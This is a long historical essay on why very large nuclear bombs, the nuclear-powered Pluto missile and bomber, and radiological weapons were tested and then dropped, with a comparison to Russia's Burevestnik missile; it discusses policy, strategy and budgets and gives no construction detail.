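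Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, later doubted that this difference was as comforting as Kahn thought. In 1961 Kahn was sure that nobody had built a doomsday system or would. In 1982 Ellsberg asked Teller about human extinction, and Teller said that thermonuclear weapons could not possibly kill "more than a quarter of the earth's population." Ellsberg compared this to a glass three-quarters full. If Ellsberg was right to be uneasy, the superpowers refused to build a single uncontrollable device but gradually built arsenals that could have close to the same effect.

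### The Soviet test

Nikita Khrushchev briefly found a use for a giant bomb as a threat. By 1961 the Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles but had deployed hardly any. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons, some of them based near Soviet borders, and the crisis over Berlin was getting worse. When a 100-megaton bomb came up in July, Khrushchev reportedly wanted it to "hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles."

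Khrushchev aimed the threat at Western opinion. On October 17 he told a Communist Party congress that Soviet scientists would soon explode a 50-megaton bomb. He said they also had a 100-megaton bomb but would not test it for fear of breaking their own windows. Ten days later the United Nations appealed to him to cancel the 50-megaton test. On October 30 a bomber dropped the bomb over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

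Andrei Sakharov, who managed the project, had the bomb's yield cut from 100 megatons to 50 for the test, which greatly reduced the fallout. He had calculated in 1958 that each megaton of even a relatively clean explosion would cause some 6,600 early deaths around the world over the next 8,000 years. On that estimate, the test would still kill about 330,000 people. He went ahead partly because he hoped that a record-breaking explosion would make this the last series of atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union continued them for another year.

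The bomb was an awkward weapon, so big that it hung partly outside the aircraft that carried it. According to CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), the Soviets probably had no missile that could carry a 100-megaton warhead across oceans, so for the time being only a bomber could deliver it. Leonid Feoktistov, a physicist at the Soviet Union's other weapons laboratory, later dismissed the bomb as just an increase in weight and size. Its designers disagreed with him about how difficult the work was, but that is a separate question from whether the military had any use for the bomb.

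Both superpowers studied 100-megaton warheads for missiles, but neither built them. The Soviet Union put warheads of up to about 25 megatons on its largest missiles, and its reasons for going no further are mostly inferred from memoirs and American intelligence. The simplest explanation is that Khrushchev had already created the fear he wanted. People were frightened because they knew the bomb had worked, and a stockpile would have added little to that. Interest in such yields has never fully disappeared, as the speculation about Russia's nuclear torpedo shows.

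### What ten times the yield buys

When the Soviet plans became public, American scientists told newspapers that a 100-megaton bomb was too big to be practical. They were applying the scaling rule that DuBridge had used to argue against the Super in 1949. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so multiplying the yield by ten multiplies the radius by only about 2.15.

Wellerstein's figures show that a 10-megaton bomb exploded at the best height causes medium damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The smaller bomb therefore covers about 280 square miles and the larger about 1,300, some 4.7 times as much. (Wellerstein calls the larger bomb a little more than twice as damaging, which is true of the radius but not of the area.) Ten 10-megaton bombs would cover nearly 2,800 square miles, about twice the area of one 100-megaton bomb, for the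 same total yield. A bomb's weight increases very roughly in proportion to its yield, so an air force that loads a 100-megaton bomb gives up something like ten 10-megaton bombs.

The comparison is even less favorable to the larger bomb when the target is a real city. McMahon had put Moscow at about 120 square miles. A city twice that size would fit inside the damage circle of one 10-megaton bomb. Most of the area that a 100-megaton bomb adds to that circle would be suburbs and countryside.

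One very large bomb does have some advantages over ten smaller ones. Each of the ten has to get through the defenses, and their circles of damage overlap or leave gaps. Damage from heat also grows faster with yield than damage from blast, and a big enough warhead exploded at high altitude could burn a vast area. A planner who expected to get only one bomber through, and did not care what it burned, might still choose the biggest bomb it could carry.

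To destroy a buried command post or missile silo, a bomb only has to land close enough, not cover a wide area. A higher yield lets it land farther away, but that distance again grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance does about as much good as multiplying the yield by eight. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs in its July 1963 briefing that greater accuracy would gain more against a hardened missile site than greater yield would. Missiles were getting more accurate, so this part of the giant bomb's mission was shrinking even as officers began to rely on it.

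### A valid requirement

In early 1962 the Sandia scientist remarked that "no known targets justify such weapons," but on February 11, 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended starting work on a very large bomb at once. On March 6 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that the Pentagon wanted the highest-yield bomb that a B-52 could carry and that would need no new nuclear tests.

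Despite the lack of targets, the Chiefs had found that "a valid military requirement exists for a limited number" of these weapons, according to *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy* (Kaysen, 1963). Carl Kaysen of the White House staff summarized their reasons for the President on May 20: Soviet targets were becoming more numerous and harder to destroy, very large bombs would be useful against targets whose position was uncertain, and the weapons would bring psychological and political advantages.

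Destroying hardened targets was a real task, but mostly a future one, since the CIA said that summer that most of the Soviet missile sites then deployed were not hardened. Uncertain position is the best of the Chiefs' arguments, because better aim does not help a crew that does not know where the target is. McMahon had made a version of it in 1949, when he said that a hydrogen bomb could miss by ten miles and still do its job. But the same argument could be made for any target, and the obvious alternative was better reconnaissance. The Sandia scientist had made fun of the psychological advantage. The scientist was wrong to say that nobody could name a target, but the Chiefs did not show that the targets they named needed this bomb.

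Planners had also spent ten years looking for a way to deliver very large bombs. The earliest American plans were to carry them by ship and explode them near enemy harbors. The Eisenhower-era bomb was meant to be dropped from high altitude, but improved Soviet air defenses made that impractical. So the Chiefs now asked for a bomb that a B-52 could release while flying low. Kaysen's background paper ruled out a missile warhead unless the government decided to build a bigger rocket.

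Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was cool toward the request. He had already warned that the effort would be the largest of its kind. Now he argued that only the President could decide, because an unwritten policy since Eisenhower's time kept the laboratories from pursuing such yields on their own initiative. In April he reported that the laboratories could build a bomb of 50 and perhaps 65 megatons, with the first ready in 1966. Kaysen thought 1967 more likely. Seaborg got his way on procedure. On May 21, less than three months after the Joint Chiefs issued their formal requirement, which the Pentagon supported, the White House ordered a study.

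Public embarrassment was again a concern. Kennedy's White House had called the Soviet bomb terrorism. Kaysen warned in a paper that an American program on this scale would not escape notice, and that some preparations already under way might reveal it. William Foster, head of the agency in charge of disarmament talks, told Seaborg that disclosure would hurt the American negotiating position and contradict the President's statements. At some point in these years the Atomic Energy Commission was ordered not to develop weapons too large to fit inside existing aircraft, probably because photographs of such a weapon would have been hard to explain.

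### The treaty and McNamara's change of position

Foster was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on August 5, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, as the National Security Archive describes. It still allowed underground tests. For giant bombs this was close to a complete ban, because an underground test has to contain the whole fireball. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, and the deepest mine in the world is two and a half miles deep.

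In the spring, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that the Soviets had "a substantial lead in very high-yield weapons," and that the treaty then under discussion was not in the national interest. Their main complaint, however, was that the Soviets could cheat with small underground tests, a concern unrelated to very large bombs. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, McCone (1963) agreed on July 2 that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead, which he placed at yields from 13 to 100 megatons. Yet he did not think such weapons would be useful against American missile silos, and he expected the Soviets to target the silos with their many warheads of about 10 megatons instead. He still concluded that a ban would put the United States at a disadvantage, but mostly because it would stop further improvement of more ordinary weapons.

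General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb, but he was willing to accept the Atomic Energy Commission's assurance that it could develop a 50-megaton one without testing. He also saw that refusing to ratify the test-ban treaty would be a political disadvantage. Power, who had asked for the 60-megaton bomb, was less flexible. According to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, he told senators in a closed session in August that the treaty was not in the country's best interests and that only American superiority was deterring war.

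McNamara had approved the March requirement, but in August he told the Senate that the United States had "no great interest" in very high yields and that smaller weapons in quantity could be more destructive. The March decision was tentative and subject to the President's approval, so it would be unfair to call this a simple reversal. His argument about damage and numbers was correct, but it had been just as correct in March. The difference was the treaty. In March the bomb would have required work from the Atomic Energy Commission and some money from the Defense Department. By August the treaty was on offer, and an active interest in giant bombs would have been an argument against ratifying it.

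The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19 (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963). Teller had testified against it. In the September 11 debate, Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said Teller was the only witness before the committee who did not think the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963).

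### Why the 50-megaton bomb died anyway

The treaty probably stopped the United States from building a 100-megaton bomb. Kaysen's paper had estimated that new designs and atmospheric tests might double the yield, at an extra cost of $20 million to $30 million, and the treaty ruled out those tests. But the smaller weapon that the Pentagon had asked for in March 1963 needed no tests, and the government turned it down even though the treaty still allowed it.

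The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) wrote on March 27 that the bomb "would have met" their recommendation of the year before, but that it would be better to put the same effort into research toward more advanced designs. They did not say that the bomb lacked a purpose, but they did not want it to remain the largest weapon available indefinitely. They also wanted the laboratories to keep working on very high yields as far as the treaty allowed, because they were unsure what weapons the country would need in the 1970s.

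McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that a B-52 could already carry two bombs from the stockpile, and that the expense of developing a single larger one was "not warranted" (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*). The gain from a larger missile warhead did not justify its cost either. Two smaller explosions do about as well as one large one, so existing bombs could substitute for a new, larger one.

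Censors removed the yields and the size of the difference from Bundy's memo, so the exact comparison is missing. The paper behind it, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance sent to Johnson on April 10, is harder to interpret because the published quotations seem to conflict. Wellerstein cites it as evidence that the Pentagon believed very high-yield weapons were "significantly superior" against very hard targets. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, quotes it as saying that a high-yield weapon would "offer only a slight margin of superiority." Vance may have been comparing different pairs of weapons, perhaps a far-off 100-megaton design in one passage and the proposed B-52 bomb in the other, but too much is blacked out for anyone outside the government to tell.

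The United States still wanted to be able to destroy deep bunkers and assigned this mission to the B-53, a bomb of about 9 megatons that entered production in 1962. The Pentagon kept some of them until the late 1990s. For the rest of the arsenal, planners had decided by the end of the 1950s that they needed more weapons of around one megaton, so that a bomber could carry several and choose its targets. The total yield of the American stockpile fell from 21,400 megatons in fiscal year 1961 to 12,400 the next year, when the last of an older and larger type of bomb left service.

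A rough test of whether the military had a use for these bombs is whether it would have taken them for free. The Joint Chiefs would certainly have taken a free 50-megaton bomb. They had targets for it and a bomber to carry it, but it never entered service because other weapons did nearly the same job at no extra cost. The Air Staff had doubts about using a 1,000-megaton bomb at any price, and no one has found evidence that any officer asked for Sundial.

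### Ready to test

To win over doubtful senators, the administration had promised to keep the laboratories strong and to stay ready to test in the atmosphere if the Soviets broke the treaty. As part of that readiness, the Atomic Energy Commission set out to be able to test a device of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of an order from the White House. In a June 1964 memo, Bundy asked Johnson whether the country needed this capability and pointed out that the Pentagon had set aside no money for the expensive tests planned to follow. Someone added a note guessing that the work could proceed at a gentler pace, but the preparations continued.

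Sandia built two oversized test casings, one of them too large to fit inside a B-52, and crews used them in training exercises for about a decade. Planners first justified the program by saying that the United States wanted a very high-yield bomb for its own bombers. By the mid-1960s few people found that convincing, and the purpose became measuring what such a bomb would do, so that the country could defend against one. The program had money, staff and a promise to the Senate behind it, and it continued after its original justification had lost support.

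The Soviets never broke the treaty. In 1968, with the war in Vietnam going badly, someone at Sandia suggested filling the big casings with gasoline and dropping them there. Planning for tests went on until 1971. In 1976 the laboratory gave NASA the special vehicle that had moved the casings, which NASA used to load parachute test equipment for the Space Shuttle.

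## Why was a nuclear-powered cruise missile cancelled after its engine worked?

Project Pluto lost its mission to ballistic missiles in 1964, the same year the 50-megaton bomb lost its mission to smaller bombs that the Air Force already had. Pluto was a joint effort by the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission to build a pilotless missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The missile would have flown into the Soviet Union very low and much faster than sound, dropped hydrogen bombs on one target after another, and crashed. Because it did not need ordinary fuel, it could also have circled for hours far from its targets while commanders decided whether to send it in.

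The project formally began in January 1957 (Parsch, 2003, *Vought SLAM (Pluto)*). The Livermore laboratory designed the reactor, and its engineers ran a first version for a few seconds at the Nevada Test Site on May 14, 1961. In May 1964 they ran a larger version, intended for flight, at full power for five minutes. (Parsch dates this run to May 20, but a magazine article from that summer gives May 22.) The Commission and the Air Force cancelled the project on July 1. It cost $260 million in total, according to the Nevada National Security Site, as the test site is now called.

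Theodore Merkle, who led the work at Livermore, said in late 1958 that existing knowledge was enough to build the engine: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" The 1964 test showed he was right about the engine, but the government decided it did not want the missile.

### The case for Pluto

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), published on the day of the cancellation, defended the missile. It argued that the missile had met every technical and budget goal, and that neither existing air defenses nor the anti-missile systems then under development, which were meant for ballistic missiles, could stop it. By its account, Pluto could be recalled or retargeted after launch, unlike a ballistic missile, and one Pluto could carry more nuclear weapons than a Polaris submarine. It also estimated that a force of 100 would cost less than $1 billion and match the striking power of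 60 such submarines, or of all 950 Minuteman ballistic missiles in service or on order.

The writer admitted that such comparisons were risky with so little detailed information available. The price looks optimistic even by the article's own figures. A hundred missiles at up to $5 million each, plus $200 million to $500 million for flight tests, would cost between $700 million and $1 billion, before bases or overruns.

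The comparison with Minuteman also assumes that the country needed a second, equally powerful force. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought it did not. He expected the existing missiles to remain invulnerable for a long time, and his department generally described new strategic weapons as unnecessary and wasteful.

The argument about defenses was stronger, because Pluto might get past a system that could stop ballistic missiles. But nobody had such a system in 1964, so Pluto's best mission would matter only if the Soviet Union built one.

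### The quarrel over a requirement

Pentagon officials had doubted the project for years. In the summer of 1961 Harold Brown, who had just succeeded Herbert York as the Pentagon's head of research, defended cuts to Pluto before a congressional subcommittee. Brown argued that Pluto had no military mission that set it apart from simpler, cheaper and better-developed weapons, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 6*. The Kennedy administration proposed $7 million for it in the next Air Force budget. The Air Force wanted $24 million, bypassed its civilian superiors, and got the full amount from Congress.

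As a compromise, the Pentagon then decided not to ask for the missile, but to have the Air Force and the Commission together spend about $20 million a year on studies and ground tests to keep developing the technology. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had supported Pluto from the start, came to consider this a waste. In April 1964 the committee cut $1.5 million from the Commission's request of $8 million, funded only the remaining tests of the existing reactor, and said the program should end unless the government decided within a year to fly it.

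The threat was meant to force the flight test the committee wanted. The Pentagon began to study a flight program and scheduled a decision for July 1. Expense was not the only concern. The magazine's writer pointed out that after a successful flight it would be difficult to explain why the country should not build the weapon. In 1950 the officials advising Truman on the hydrogen bomb had expected a successful test to create similar pressure to build it.

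The House Appropriations Committee reported on June 11 that the full-power run in May had amply shown that the engine worked. Since there was "still no military system or requirement" for it, the committee saw no reason to continue development. It left $1 million to mothball the project until someone produced a requirement. The government could justify spending on an unproven engine as research, but once the engine worked, further spending required a military mission.

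Representative Melvin Price, a longtime supporter of Pluto, protested that a requirement already existed in effect, because the Air Force told Congress every year that it needed a fast, low-flying aircraft, "manned or unmanned." The Air Force did want such an aircraft, but an ordinary bomber might have met that need, and nobody at the Pentagon would sign a formal requirement for this missile. Pluto's supporters in Congress helped to end it by insisting that officials say whether they wanted it, although the Appropriations Committee might well have cut the money anyway.

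### Why the Pentagon did not want it

Ballistic missiles explain most of the Pentagon's indifference. They had already displaced other weapons by 1961, when Kennedy, in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, retired the Snark, a slower long-range cruise missile already in service. He called it obsolete and of marginal value "in view of ICBM developments" (ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles), though he also called it unreliable. In the same message he reduced the B-70, a new supersonic bomber, to a few prototypes because missiles would do its job for less money. By 1964 ballistic missiles could reach any target that Pluto could, and sooner. Parsch estimates that Pluto could not have entered service before 1970.

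A second objection was the danger to people under the missile's path. According to the Nevada National Security Site, some in the military worried that Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate" them, including people in allied countries. Merkle thought the radioactivity too slight to cause serious concern, and the magazine's writer also reported that it would not endanger people on the ground. Neither claim covers the shock wave from a large missile flying just above the rooftops at three times the speed of sound. Pluto had the range to fly around some allies, but many western approaches to the Soviet Union lay over or near them.

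Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that policymakers found the weapon too provocative and feared that the Soviet Union would copy it, leaving the United States facing a missile it could not stop. This is the least convincing explanation. The magazine's writer treated the difficulty of defending against Pluto as its chief merit and did not mention a Soviet copy. The United States also already faced Soviet ballistic missiles it could not stop, so a Soviet Pluto would have added little danger. The fear may have been real, but it would have been a weak reason to cancel Pluto when ballistic missiles had already made it unnecessary.

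The last problem was where to test the missile. Nobody could fly it over land, since a crash might have spread radioactivity over thirty square miles. The planners proposed to fly it in figure eights over the Pacific near Wake Island and then drop it into the ocean. Parsch notes that they never had a good answer for what to do if it went out of control. The Pentagon would have faced this problem even if it had badly wanted the missile, and a commander could hardly rely on a weapon that had never been flown.

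Later accounts tend to give safety more weight than the congressional debate of 1964 did. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns. The Appropriations Committee's stated reason was that there was no requirement for the missile. Later writers may be projecting their own era's concern about radioactive pollution onto 1964, but officials at the time also had good reason not to publicize that an American weapon might kill allied civilians. Both explanations could be correct, because the lack of a requirement made the safety risks harder to justify. The Pentagon might have accepted the danger to allies and the risky tests, as it accepted other dangers, if no other weapon could have reached Moscow, but it had no reason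 to when ballistic missiles could.

In 1961 the Air Force would almost certainly have taken Pluto for free, since it fought for the program's funding. Whether it would have done so by 1964 is less clear, because even a free missile would have needed somewhere to fly and a route that allies could tolerate.

The United States cancelled Pluto after a successful engine test, but it kept a large and growing missile force that could do the same job. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than its timing suggests.

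### The nuclear bomber

The Air Force had also tried to build a crewed bomber powered by a reactor. The idea dated from 1946, and the plane was meant to stay in the air for days. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the program had cost about $1.04 billion when it ended in 1961, four times as much as Pluto. In those fifteen years nobody had flown a plane on nuclear power or built a prototype.

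In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a nuclear-powered aircraft had military potential and that an early flight would be in the national interest, but they could not state a military requirement or say what weapon it would become. York, then still the Pentagon's head of research, reviewed the program that July, and his office concluded that no reasonable program could give the armed forces a dependable aircraft before about 1970. Nobody knew what the military would need by then, so nobody could say what the plane was for or prove that it would be useless. The office thought most of the money had gone into shortcuts to an early flight, and the program was still at least four years away from flying even an engine that could "just barely fly."

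The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the early flight anyway, partly for the non-military purpose of raising the world's confidence in American science. The program still employed more than 7,000 people at its contractors when it ended, which may help explain why it lasted fifteen years.

Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in his March 1961 message, writing that the possibility of a militarily useful one was still "very remote". Even a first experimental flight would have cost at least another $1 billion. Missiles were part of the background, as they were for the B-70, but Kennedy's stated reasons were the plane's excessive cost and the low chance that it would work well enough to be useful.

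During an earlier reorganization of the bomber program, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that it would be deplorable to develop an advanced reactor and then discover that the armed forces had no requirement for it. The bomber's engineers never got far enough for that to happen, but Pluto's engineers built a working reactor that the armed forces turned out not to need.

### Burevestnik

In a March 2018 speech, President Vladimir Putin presented six new strategic weapons, including Burevestnik ("storm petrel"), a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Testing seems to have begun around 2016. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites a count by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, of at least 13 tests with only two partial successes.

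In August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, on Russia's Arctic coast, killed five people. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said the dead were its employees and that rocket fuel had ignited after a missile test on an offshore platform. Walberque's *The 9M730 Burevestnik Nears Readiness* reports that the company said the employees had been working on a nuclear power source inside the rocket. Cole attributes the accident to a Burevestnik test, and CSIS considers that likely.

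Putin announced a successful test of the Burevestnik in October 2023. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts were skeptical about the missile. On October 21, 2025, the Russian military launched another Burevestnik from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said that it flew 14,000 kilometers in 15 hours. Norway confirmed the launch, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, thought it was the first successful long-endurance test.

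Two MIT researchers later worked out how Russia's Skyfall missile probably flew. If they are right, its flight was the first by any nuclear-powered aircraft, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). One analyst told NPR that the missile was "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one.

In November 2025 Putin gave awards to the missile's designers and announced that it was ready for deployment. Late that month Cole found little independently verified information about whether it was operational. CSIS wrote soon after the October test that Russia had not fielded the missile and might still be a long way from doing so. The Kyiv Independent reports that American researchers had earlier identified a possible base beside a store of nuclear warheads. In August 2026 both of the aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests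 were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), and a Norwegian analyst thought another test might be coming.

### What Moscow says it is for

Russia says its Burevestnik missile can get past American missile defenses. Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defense magazine, gave the fullest version of this argument to Russian state media (Mulko 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*). He argued that Russia needs a weapon that flies low and is hard to see because the United States is planning Golden Dome, a missile shield meant to include interceptors in orbit. Putin has made a broader claim since 2018, that Russia had to respond after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The treaty had limited both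 countries' missile defenses.

The magazine's writer had made almost the same argument for Pluto in 1964. The danger was hypothetical then, but Russia now faces a rival that has left the treaty and is spending heavily on defenses. A weapon that does not follow a ballistic path therefore makes more sense as insurance for Russia today than it did for the United States in 1964.

How much Burevestnik adds to Russia's arsenal depends on whether American defenses could stop a Russian attack. CSIS analysts Patrycja Bazylczyk and Hannah Freeman say they could not. They expect Golden Dome to protect selected places and leave Russia able to retaliate with or without new weapons. They think ballistic missiles and other existing weapons can do the same job as Burevestnik, so it does not change the balance between the two countries. They also quote Putin's 2001 statement that Russia had long had an effective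 way to overcome missile defenses and that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not threaten its security.

Bazylczyk and Freeman support missile defense and argue that it makes war less likely, so they have some reason to play down its part in Russia's decision. But their judgment that Russian missiles would still get through agrees with what Putin said in 2001, which makes it harder to dismiss. Golden Dome cannot have been the original reason for a weapon that Russia was testing around 2016, though a Russian planner could reply that the missile is for the defenses of the 2040s rather than today's.

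Burevestnik is also less able to get past defenses than Pluto would have been. Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometers an hour, roughly that of an airliner, while Pluto was meant to fly several times faster. Flying low shortens the warning from ground radar, but CSIS points out that defenders have shot down large numbers of ordinary cruise missiles in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea. A ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, whereas Burevestnik would take many hours. It could be used for late retaliation if its crews and launchers survived the first attack.

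After the 2025 test, Putin proposed "identifying possible ways to use" Burevestnik and called for work on the bases it would need (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). This could be the routine staff work any armed force does before it accepts a new weapon. But the Appropriations Committee had refused to fund Pluto until someone could say how it would be used, and Putin was raising that question more than seven years after he unveiled Burevestnik.

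### A new mission or new politics?

The politics had changed more than the mission. Bazylczyk and Freeman think the test was meant to frighten American officials while Washington was considering sending long-range Tomahawk missiles to Ukraine. They also connect it to Putin's offer to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it expired in February 2026. A new missile that the treaty did not cover made it look as though Russia could expand its forces without an agreement. The announcement came after plans for a summit with President Trump collapsed, and Hopkins, in *Vladimir Putin says Russia now has nuclear-powered missile*, called it a pointed message to the West. Trump replied that it was "not appropriate" and that Moscow knew an American nuclear submarine was just off its shore.

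A weapon can be useful for frightening a rival, as Khrushchev's 50-megaton bomb was, but a single explosion gave him most of what he wanted. That is a reason to doubt that Russia will build Burevestnik in large numbers, although Putin has promised to deploy it and Khrushchev did not promise to deploy his bomb.

The objections to Pluto also matter less in Russia. A missile flying from the Russian Arctic to North America would not pass over a Russian ally. Russia was willing to test Burevestnik on its own Arctic territory, where its neighbors could object but not prevent it. No body like the House Appropriations Committee could publicly end the program for lack of a military requirement. Putin had praised the missile to the whole country before it worked, so abandoning it after the failures and deaths would have embarrassed him. Some of this is inference, because the Russian government has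 not published its deliberations.

How Russia deploys the missile will be the clearest evidence of its purpose. If Russia puts a substantial number into service and trains crews to launch them after an attack, its military probably believes in the mission of getting past missile defenses. If it builds only a handful and shows them off in occasional tests, that would suggest their main purpose is to attract attention.

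## Why were radiological weapons tested and then dropped?

Ballistic missiles made Pluto unnecessary while engineers were still working on it. Radiological weapons, which are meant to spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, had competition too, from the chemical and nuclear weapons that the governments testing them were also developing from the start. A state might want a radiological weapon to kill large numbers of people or sabotage a site, but military planners were most interested in using one to keep an enemy out of an area.

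In May 1941 an American science fiction magazine published a story by Robert Heinlein in which aircraft scatter radioactive dust over enemy territory. That month a committee of scientists advising the US government listed three military uses for atomic fission, putting radioactive material dropped from aircraft first, ahead of power for submarines and "violently explosive bombs." American and British officers later worried that Germany might use radioactive material this way, and they took precautions against it when they planned the invasion of Normandy.

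### Five countries, one set of questions

Historians paid little attention to what happened next until Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter compared the American and Soviet programs in a 2020 article. With Hanna Notte, they extended the comparison to Britain, Egypt and Iraq in *Death Dust*. To compare the countries, they asked in each case whether the push for the weapon came from scientists or political leaders, whether its backers won support before or after a formal decision, and when fear of a rival began to matter.

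Evidence on the American program includes a presidential committee's report on human radiation experiments, which President Clinton released in 1995. Evidence on the Soviet program includes declassified papers in the online library of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The Egyptian case rests largely on Israeli claims and on court records from Austria, Germany and Switzerland.

Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq tested radiological weapons. Each ran several tests before deciding against deployment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020). Britain and Egypt stopped before testing.

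All five programs ended without putting radiological weapons into service, so comparing them cannot show which obstacle was decisive. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that no single theory explains all five cases. The differences in timing are still informative, especially those between the two superpowers.

### Why the United States stopped

The American program lasted from the early 1940s until about 1954. The scientists and technical officials who backed it persuaded enough of their military counterparts to get the weapons tested, but they failed to win over the armed services as a whole, Congress or the White House.

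One problem with radiological weapons was production. In an interview about the 2020 article, Potter and colleagues said that the program never had its own production plants because the government gave priority to material for nuclear bombs. Radiological weapons had looked like a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb, but they needed some of the same scarce resources and were hard to make and maintain. Bidgood said in The International Security Podcast's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021) that they can look like a poor man's nuclear weapon but bring technical problems of their own.

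Radiological weapons also lacked a convincing military use. Armies already had chemical weapons for keeping an enemy off a piece of ground and atomic bombs for destroying cities. Bidgood added, more tentatively, that planners may prefer weapons that work like ordinary bombs and bullets, which radiological weapons do not.

Some offices welcomed the radiological weapons program because it gave them a new reason to exist, but they had to compete for money with a better-established chemical weapons program and a fast-growing nuclear weapons complex. Usha Sahay, a journalist who joined Bidgood on the podcast, said that governments rarely choose weapons based only on foreign threats and that arguments over budget shares matter a great deal.

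American intelligence did not know that the Soviet Union had a radiological program, so the Soviet threat hardly came up in the debate over radiological weapons. Fear that only the Soviets would have the hydrogen bomb had helped win support for building it. Advocates of radiological weapons could not make the same argument, although it would have been partly true.

Bidgood left open whether the United States would have valued the weapon more if it had known. Better intelligence would quite possibly have kept the American program going for a few more years. The services could have answered that atomic bombs were enough to deter a radiological attack, but the General Advisory Committee had used the same reasoning against the hydrogen bomb and lost.

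The services probably would not have wanted the weapon even if it had cost them nothing. The Air Force fought for Pluto, and the Joint Chiefs formally asked for a very large bomb, but Potter and colleagues found no comparable demand for radiological weapons. The American cancellation is therefore a clearer case of a weapon without a mission than either of those. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of restraint, even though it came after testing.

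### Why the Soviet program lasted longer

Soviet leaders began seriously pursuing radiological weapons in 1947. Their spies had told them a lot about the American program, though Bidgood thinks they probably overestimated how much the Americans cared about it. The Soviet Union later tested prototypes. Some of the people involved advised on *Silver Dust*, a 1953 film that accused the United States of testing radioactive dust on innocent civilians.

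The Soviet program faded by about 1958. Potter and colleagues give several reasons, including competition from chemical and nuclear weapons, obstacles within the Soviet arms industry, the end of the American program and the loss of the weapon's main supporters. Concern for health and safety played a smaller part.

Better weapons cannot fully explain why the Soviet radiological program ended, because it continued for about five years after the first partly thermonuclear Soviet test. Unlike the American program, it had high-level patrons. By 1958 they had died, retired or otherwise left, and nobody of similar rank had replaced them. A senior sponsor can keep a weapons program going after its military case has weakened, as members of Congress did for the American nuclear bomber.

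The other difference was fear of a rival program. The Soviet program began partly in response to American work and ended a few years after that work stopped. Bidgood reasonably takes this as a sign that perceived threats mattered, but the patrons were leaving during the same years, and the two causes cannot be separated using the surviving records. Arms-race pressure seems to have depended on what each side believed about the other. The Soviet Union overestimated the American program and responded to it, while the United States did not know about the Soviet program and so did not respond.

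### Britain, Egypt and Iraq

Britain began looking into radiological weapons in 1940 and resumed the work after the war. Only a handful of officials and scientists knew about it, and two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, were Soviet spies. The weapons' few British advocates eventually conceded that they compared badly with chemical weapons and even worse with nuclear ones. Scientists at the British atomic research center kept discussing them for a while after the country's first nuclear test in October 1952, but official interest had more or less ended.

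The British case fits a pattern in which states lose interest in radiological weapons once they have nuclear ones, but Egypt and Iraq are exceptions because neither ever built a nuclear weapon.

Egypt's effort in the early 1960s was small and depended almost entirely on foreigners. The main witness was Otto Joklik, a self-described arms dealer who was probably working for Israeli intelligence. Documents collected by Swiss investigators link him to a project to make radiological artillery shells. American intelligence officers doubted both Joklik and the Israeli warnings. Potter and colleagues conclude that Egypt probably did have a program and that it gave the program up for reasons unrelated to any progress toward a nuclear bomb. This case deserves the least weight because so much of the evidence comes from Egypt's enemies.

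Iraq went much further. United Nations inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Saddam Hussein's government had tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran. American intelligence had known nothing about the tests. The program had a powerful sponsor in Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the arms industry and gave scientists unusual freedom to propose new weapons. Potter and colleagues attribute the program's end to technical and political obstacles. Iraq was also already using effective chemical weapons against Iranian troops, so a radiological weapon for the same battlefield would have had to outperform them.

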